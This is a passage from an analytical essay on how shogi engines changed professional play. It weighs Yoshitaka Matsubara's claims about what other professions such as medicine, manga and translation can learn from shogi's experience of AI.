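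Matsubara thinks Fujii is strong because he plays moves that an engine would choose but a human would be too frightened to make. The game illustrates this well, and also shows how far preparation now reaches. But it is better evidence about Fujii than about professionals in general. Matsubara said in the same lecture that professionals are stronger than they were ten years ago.

A project on which Matsubara was a co-investigator had tested something very close to that claim. Takeshi Ito and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *人智を超えるゲームAIを利用した知の拡張* ("Extending human knowledge with game AI beyond human capabilities"). They compared professional games from before and after about 2017, when strong engines became easy for players to obtain. In the first 40 moves, the rate at which professionals played the engine's move rose sharply. For the rest of the game, they measured average loss,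 which Yamashita had used to rate champions, in positions that were still close. They found no significant change and concluded that the professionals' strength had not clearly grown.

Saito and Ito (2022) found one exception in *将棋AIがプロ棋士の棋譜に与えた影響* ("The influence of shogi AI on professional players' games"). Average loss rose in the opening, but after move 41 it rose only among players in the A class, the top class of the professionals' league. A rise in loss would normally mean worse play, but players were also choosing the engine's opening moves more often. Saito and Ito were therefore probably recording losses as negative numbers, in which case the A-class players had improved throughout the game. In a follow-up, Saito and Ito (2023) found that the nine highest-rated players scored significantly better than professionals as a whole, which is unsurprising and doesn't show that engines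 made them better.

Matsubara may still be right in a practical sense. A player who reaches move 40 with a better position will win more games, even if he plays no better afterwards. Today's openings also leave kings more exposed, so it may take more skill to keep the average loss unchanged. And professionals may have improved since Ito's project ended. But the measurements support Matsubara's claim only for the opening and perhaps for elite players.

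### The costs of preparation

Yoshiharu Habu, then 55, described the main danger of relying on engines in *AIと未知* ("AI and the unknown"), a magazine piece of April 2026. Before engines, he wrote, a player reached a difficult position by his own reasoning, like a climber going up a mountain step by step. A player who has left that reasoning to an engine and then meets an unexpected move is like someone dropped by helicopter at 1,000 metres and told to start climbing. Even experienced professionals tend to make mistakes at that moment. Kimura had made the same observation eight years earlier about players who memorised lines without understanding them.

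Ito's results neither confirm nor refute this. Players evidently did not get worse overall after move 40, but preparation often runs well beyond that point. Takatsu and his colleagues noted that bishop-exchange games often follow known lines past move 50. Memorised engine moves should have reduced the average loss. Since it did not clearly improve, players may have played worse once their preparation ran out. Testing this would require separating prepared moves from unprepared ones.

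Habu did not think that AI necessarily weakens people's thinking. He suggested that it could shorten five years of learning to six months for someone who brings their own questions to it. He recommended also practising without it and debating positions with other people.

Some people at the May 2026 computer championship feared that AI would eventually find a way for the first player to win every time. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the program moving first won 83.9% of the time in the final league. Eight programs played each other once, for 28 games in total, so the percentage corresponds to 23.5 points out of 28 with draws counted as half. That advantage is far too large to be a fluke, but a few dozen games between programs cannot show whether the first player will eventually be able to win every time.

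So far, the larger first-player advantage in engine games has not carried over to human play. In Kosaku's data, the first player won 54% of professional games in 2011 and 53% in 2021. People cannot remember or reproduce everything an engine would do, and the second player can leave the known line, as Nagase did. The second player is at risk in the openings that players study most deeply, where he may have to accept a slightly worse position to take his opponent out of preparation.

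### Advanced shogi and hospitality shogi

Matsubara proposed two new forms of the game in 2015. In one of them, advanced shogi, a human and a program play together on each side. Chess players had already tried this, and he expected such pairs to be stronger than either a human or a program alone. That was reasonable at the time, because programs were roughly level with the best players, and a human partner might have noticed a blind spot like AWAKE's or picked an opening that suited the engine, as Akara's team had done.

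The human's contribution is much less clear now. Takatsu and his colleagues put the average professional at about 3000 on the scale of an internet shogi club and the engine Kristallweizen at about 4600. Under the usual rating formula, a gap of 1,600 points gives the professional about one chance in 10,000 of winning a game. The conversion between scales is rough, but even half that gap would give him only about one chance in 100. When he and the engine disagreed, he would nearly always do better to play the engine's move. He might still contribute by choosing between two engines that disagreed, or by managing the clock, but Matsubara offered no shogi results showing that this helps. The better argument for advanced shogi today is that the human might learn from it and spectators might enjoy the games.

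Hospitality shogi seems more promising because it does not need the human to improve the program's play. Its Japanese name, *settai shōgi*, refers to entertaining clients and guests. The program would give anyone, from a beginner to Habu, an exciting game that a single move could decide. It would have to work out the opponent's level from their moves, adjust its play to match, and ease off without the opponent noticing. Matsubara thought this was technically harder than making a program strong, and more interesting as research.

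Parts of such a program already exist. Ito's group found that a program that adjusts its strength as it plays can estimate a player's rating quite accurately after about five games. That is useful for a regular opponent but too slow for a stranger's first game. The program also needs to make mistakes that look human, since players would soon recognize a strong engine that blunders at random. Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda (2022) built models that generally predict human shogi moves well. When a model's prediction was uncertain, they could improve it by consulting engines that search ahead. Choosing a likely human move is still easier than keeping a whole game close without arousing suspicion.

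Kimura's experience suggests that such a program would help beginners. They lose constantly, often to someone who enjoys beating them, and many give up. Some adults are also embarrassed to let a teacher see their moves. Kimura had wanted a good teaching program since 2005, when a programmer mentioned hoping to write one. He thought it would bring more people to the game but also take work from the professionals who give lessons.

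## What Matsubara thinks other professions can learn from shogi

At the end of his May 2015 slides, Matsubara called shogi a very good example for thinking about how people and AI will live together. He was still using it ten years later at the Ministry of Finance. He never set the argument out step by step, but his talks from those years add up to something like this:

1. Shogi and go fell to machines early because their rules are clear and a player has only a limited range of things to consider (2018).
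2. People resist when a machine learns to do something central to their dignity or their work (2025). They resist more when the skill is intellectual, because nothing has ever rivalled them there (2017 and 2018).
3. In shogi the resistance faded once programs were clearly stronger, and the players used them to improve (2025).
4. Machines will gradually overtake people in other fields too (2018). Those fields should expect friction and then cooperation (2025), and they can prepare by watching shogi (2015 and 2018).

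He also warns against assuming that machines cannot create, since shogi programs have found moves that professionals missed. Another risk is that other fields copy the pass-by strategy and avoid an open comparison with the machine. He adds that machines can keep improving after they overtake people, and that a strong answer without reasons is a problem in fields where more than a game is at stake.

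### Clear rules and open-ended problems

In a lecture printed in August 2018, Matsubara said that AI is best at finding good answers quickly under fixed conditions. Most real problems have unclear rules and no obvious limits. He expected people to keep handling these themselves "for the time being", and to consult AI where they could narrow the conditions. In his talk on education that November, he said that AI would handle a real problem by first reducing it to something like shogi or go.

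Matsubara thought tasks such as writing haiku were hard for AI because the standard of success is vague and comes from outside. He gave the example of a contest at Hokkaido University in July 2018, where five people competed against a program to write haiku, with three minutes for each poem. Each poem had to begin with the last two characters of the one before, and haiku professionals marked them out of ten. The human team won, though the program wrote the poem with the highest mark.

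By April 2025 he was saying that the most advanced AI was tackling problems with unclear rules but was still often worse at them than human experts. He also thought ordinary work was easier for AI than top-level work, because it had more examples of ordinary work to learn from.

Shogi is a counterexample to that last point. In 2015 Matsubara himself described how developers were replacing human game records with games between programs. This gave the programs practice in positions people seldom reach, such as those where a king has entered the enemy camp. Tsukada had used such a position to earn his draw in 2013. The programs did not need expert examples because they could learn which play worked from the result of each game.

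So a clear way to check the result may matter more than clear rules. Programming has no rule book like shogi's, but a developer can run a program and see whether it works. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

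Matsubara's own examples from 2025 fit this. He told the ministry that GPT-4 had passed the American bar and medical licensing exams around 2023, and that two newer models had just reached the pass mark for every course in the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. These exams cover many subjects, but all of them have a way to mark the answers.

Medicine is a harder test of Matsubara's view. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes a diagnostic system that Microsoft built and tested on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of them, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

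The comparison was also a handicap match, this time in the machine's favour. The 21 American and British doctors, who scored 19.9%, were all generalists and had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. But the handicap affected only the doctors' score, and the system's 85% is impressive on its own.

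The Microsoft study used published cases, whose diagnoses are already known, unlike those of patients in a waiting room. This reduces medicine to something like shogi, as Matsubara said AI would have to do. But a surprising amount of diagnosis seems to be reducible in this way, though most people in 2018 would have called it an open-ended problem.

Matsubara has also worked in manga, a field where nobody can look up the answer. He took part in two projects that used AI to help create new manga in the style of Osamu Tezuka, the author of *Astro Boy*. In the 2025 lecture, he estimated that AI contributed about a tenth of the first, in 2020, and about three-tenths of the second, in 2023, which could use generative AI. These are one participant's rough figures, but they suggest that people still did most of the work in 2023 and that their share was shrinking.

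Matsubara's 2025 statement that experts often still lead therefore fits manga better than diagnosis. His 2018 forecast is harder to judge because "for the time being" has no date. He can fairly reply that he always expected the boundary to move, but it has moved a long way. In 2017 he showed a list of Japanese jobs that would be hard for AI to take over, from a study by the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne and Nomura Research Institute. The list included copywriters and art directors. By 2025 he was telling ministry officials that AI was beginning to do work that depends on taste and feeling.

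### Answers without reasons

In the August 2018 lecture, Matsubara recalled asking a professional player to commentate on a tournament between shogi programs. The player asked whether commentary was really needed. The programs' moves had gone beyond human understanding, so a commentator could no longer explain their purpose.

Matsubara said one can argue that winning is enough in shogi, but that nobody in medicine or finance would accept being told to take a drug or buy a share without a reason. Researchers around the world were trying to make AI's decisions explainable, but he thought it would take a while.

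In October 2017 Habu joined a discussion that Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, published as *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係* ("The relationship between AI and people that holds the key to Society 5.0"). An executive asked him whether players understood why an engine's new move was good before they played it. Habu thought they probably did not. He also said that a new technology needs some person or mechanism to explain it before people will accept it, which is close to Matsubara's view. But by his own account, his colleagues had adopted the engines' moves anyway.

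Shogi players can try an engine's move at home, see what follows, and lose no more than a game if it turns out badly. Matsubara's claim about how many other fields resemble shogi in this respect seems too strong. Aspirin had a record of working, so patients took it for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. In 2025 Matsubara himself mentioned that securities firms were using AI to decide what to buy and sell.

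Matsubara makes a better argument in his history of the field. He said the medical "expert systems" of the 1980s did better than young doctors on average but worse than specialists, and sometimes made mistakes no human would make, so doctors did not adopt them. A doctor who can see the reasons for a system's diagnosis or prescription may catch such a mistake before the patient takes the drug. Even a system that is right 85% of the time gives 15 wrong diagnoses in every hundred cases, and the doctor needs some way to identify them.

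In 2025 Matsubara said that researchers could now explain AI's answers to some extent. Kochi University of Technology's *At which point does AI make mistakes*, a profile of the game researcher Kiminori Matsuzaki, still describes the problem as unsolved. For chatbots, Matsubara also suggested a practical substitute for an explanation, similar to Akara's vote, which was to ask several of them the same question and more or less trust the answer if they agree. This is sensible, but agreement means less if the chatbots learned from the same texts and share the same errors. Yamashita had a similar worry about using an engine to mark the games of similar engines.

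### Why people resist

In his 2017 slides, Matsubara asked why losing to a program at shogi should hurt when losing a 100-metre race to a car does not. He answered that people are used to losing to animals and machines in physical strength but had never lost to them in intellect. In 2018 he described the resulting hostility as instinctive and said it would take some time to fade.

Matsubara's comparison of the present with the time of the Luddites, in the same 2017 slides, complicates this explanation. The Luddites smashed machines during the industrial revolution, when machines were replacing physical labour. So people have also fiercely resisted losing to machines in physical work when their living depended on it. Sprinters do not mind cars because people still pay to watch sprinting.

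His 2025 account is better because it also considers people's livelihoods. He told the ministry that people naturally feel their dignity or existence is threatened when something else learns to do what they value or work at. He applied this to generative AI, which had set off several angry disputes on social media. He thought these were partly unavoidable during a transition, and asked people to be broad-minded about AI.

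That may underrate the complaint. Earlier in the lecture he explained that OpenAI had gathered text from the internet without asking or paying the copyright holders, and that American newspapers were suing it. Someone who objects to that has a grievance about property, which time alone won't settle. Bonanza also learned from professionals' games, but it did not then sell games in their place.

The Meijin's defeat also gave shogi an unusually clear end to its argument over the programs' quality. Illustrators and translators can dispute a machine's quality for years, with some justification, because their work has no final score. If other fields adopt the pass-by strategy, they will delay even the comparisons they could make. Matsubara may be right that acceptance comes after clear defeat, but if so, many professions will go through a longer period of friction than shogi did.

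Matsubara's own view of creativity may not help other professions. In a June 2023 discussion printed in the University of Tokyo's *Go, music and AI* (2023), he said that creativity was one ability among many, and compared AI to eyeglasses, which enlarge what we can already see. Arisa Ema, who studies science and technology in society, objected to asking whether AI is creative at all. She thought that calling it creative makes people feel their dignity is threatened, and preferred to call it a tool for which people are responsible. But if machines produce valuable new work, as they have in shogi, calling them tools will not reassure the people who used to produce it.

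### The motor car

Matsubara considers a ban on generative AI pointless because, he argued, once people know that something is possible, they'll work out how to make it, as Japanese craftsmen did when they got hold of a foreign gun. He also compared generative AI to the car, saying that people travelled by carriage until the Model T Ford arrived and other companies quickly copied it. (He called the Model T the world's first car, but Karl Benz had patented one more than twenty years earlier.)

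Matsubara expects people to treat generative AI as they treat cars, as a dangerous but productive tool that they will use whether they like it or not. Cars began with no licences or speed limits. Society added those rules later, and it still tolerates some deaths because cars are so useful.

The best AI models have needed enormous numbers of expensive chips, which makes them harder to copy than a gun that a craftsman can reproduce in his workshop. Matsubara can answer this objection with DeepSeek, a Chinese model that he described as both open and very cheap to make. Even so, the comparison is a better argument for regulation than for resignation, since licences and speed limits work even though everyone knows how to build a car.

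The comparison with coachmen also fits badly with what he says about shogi. The car did not help coachmen become better coachmen. Their customers wanted to get somewhere, and most of the trade disappeared.

### Selling contests and selling results

Professional shogi players are more like sprinters, who still race although cars are faster, than coachmen, whom cars replaced. They sell games between people, and people still watch those games even though programs play better. News On Japan's *What AI Cannot Replace* reported in December 2026 that Fujii had won the Kisei title for the seventh year running, in a championship that carries the name of its sponsor, Hulic. He told Hulic's chairman that independent thinking, intuition and the enjoyment of a challenge matter more as AI improves. These qualities matter to the people who watch him play.

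At the University of Tokyo discussion, the Go professional Hirofumi Ohashi recalled a move that Asami Ueno had played in a title match. AI would have rated it a bad move, but it thrilled the professionals who were watching. Mistakes in medicine don't have this appeal, because patients want a correct diagnosis.

Doctors, translators and programmers mostly sell results. A customer who can get the same result from a machine for less money has little reason to keep paying a person. Matsubara himself said in 2025 that he used generative AI for delicate phrases in his English emails, checking them afterwards, and he recommended it for translating papers. He also said it could do his students' programming homework perfectly. Even in shogi, the parts of a professional's income that depend on results are less secure. Kimura predicted, for example, that a good teaching program would take work from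 teachers.

The difference also affects whether people improve. Shogi players may not consult an engine during a game, so they have to learn from it beforehand. Most workers have no such rule. In April 2026 Habu said that people now mainly use AI to take over tiresome tasks, and that it was a waste to use it only to save effort when it could develop their abilities. He is surely right that it could, but an employee with a deadline has good reason to let AI do the writing. The evidence that shogi professionals have improved is mostly limited to the opening, and even that improvement may depend on a ban that few other fields would consider.

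Shogi players also have one small association that can deal with sponsors and set rules for all of them, while freelance translators have nothing comparable. In 2015 Matsubara also pointed to chess as a game that had survived, and he could add go. But all three games are contests with clear rules and organised professionals, so we learn little more about translation from all three than from shogi alone.

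One of Matsubara's two good replies is that many jobs that seem to sell results also sell something else. In 2017 he listed emotional support and judgement in unexpected situations among the things people would do better "for a while". A patient may want both from a doctor who is no longer the best diagnostician available, though it is unclear how much patients would pay for them separately.

Matsubara could also say that he never promised that every job would survive. In the optimistic future he sketched in 2017, computers handle production and provide everyone with a basic income, and people spend their lives doing what they like. The economist Tomohiro Inoue describes a rougher version of this future. In his 2026 slides, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the society of 2050"), he restated his forecast of explosive growth alongside serious unemployment. He thinks the economy could slump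 if demand cannot keep up, and that a basic income will be necessary. In both futures, displaced workers would depend on a basic income, a public policy that shogi players never needed, and people can't learn from shogi how to bring it about.

### Human plus smartphone

Matsubara's most ambitious suggestion is to change what we count as a person's ability. In 2018 he described his picture of the future as "a human with a smartphone", in which the two would divide the work and both would get better. In 2025 he went further and proposed updating the concept of the human to include the device. He pointed out that people already leave telephone numbers and the writing of Chinese characters to their phones, and largely let them decide where to eat on a business trip. He admitted that people might think less as a result, but they can do more with the phone than without it, and he was content with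 that.

Professional shogi made the opposite choice when it banned smartphones from games. That makes sense for a contest, where the audience comes to see what the player can do alone. An employer or a patient usually cares what the person and the machine can do together, so Matsubara's proposal suits shogi less well than it suits professions that sell results.

Collaboration with AI still requires the person to contribute something, and a shogi professional paired with a modern engine hardly can. Matsubara estimates that people contributed about 70% of the work on the second Tezuka project. The Microsoft figures compare physicians with the system, so they do not measure how well a physician would do with its help.

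Matsubara's latest view of people's role alongside AI comes from a summary by the consulting firm DEFiDE, which announced an interview with him in June 2026. The announcement appeared in Washinmura's *AI Future Talks* (2026). According to the summary, he thinks generative AI is changing from a tool into a partner, and he wants people to keep developing their ability to ask questions and their will to create. AI would produce the words or pictures, and people would give them meaning and value. This agrees with his 2018 remark that AI has no motivation of its own, but it gives people a smaller role than he did that year, when he expected most of the world's real problems to be left to them.
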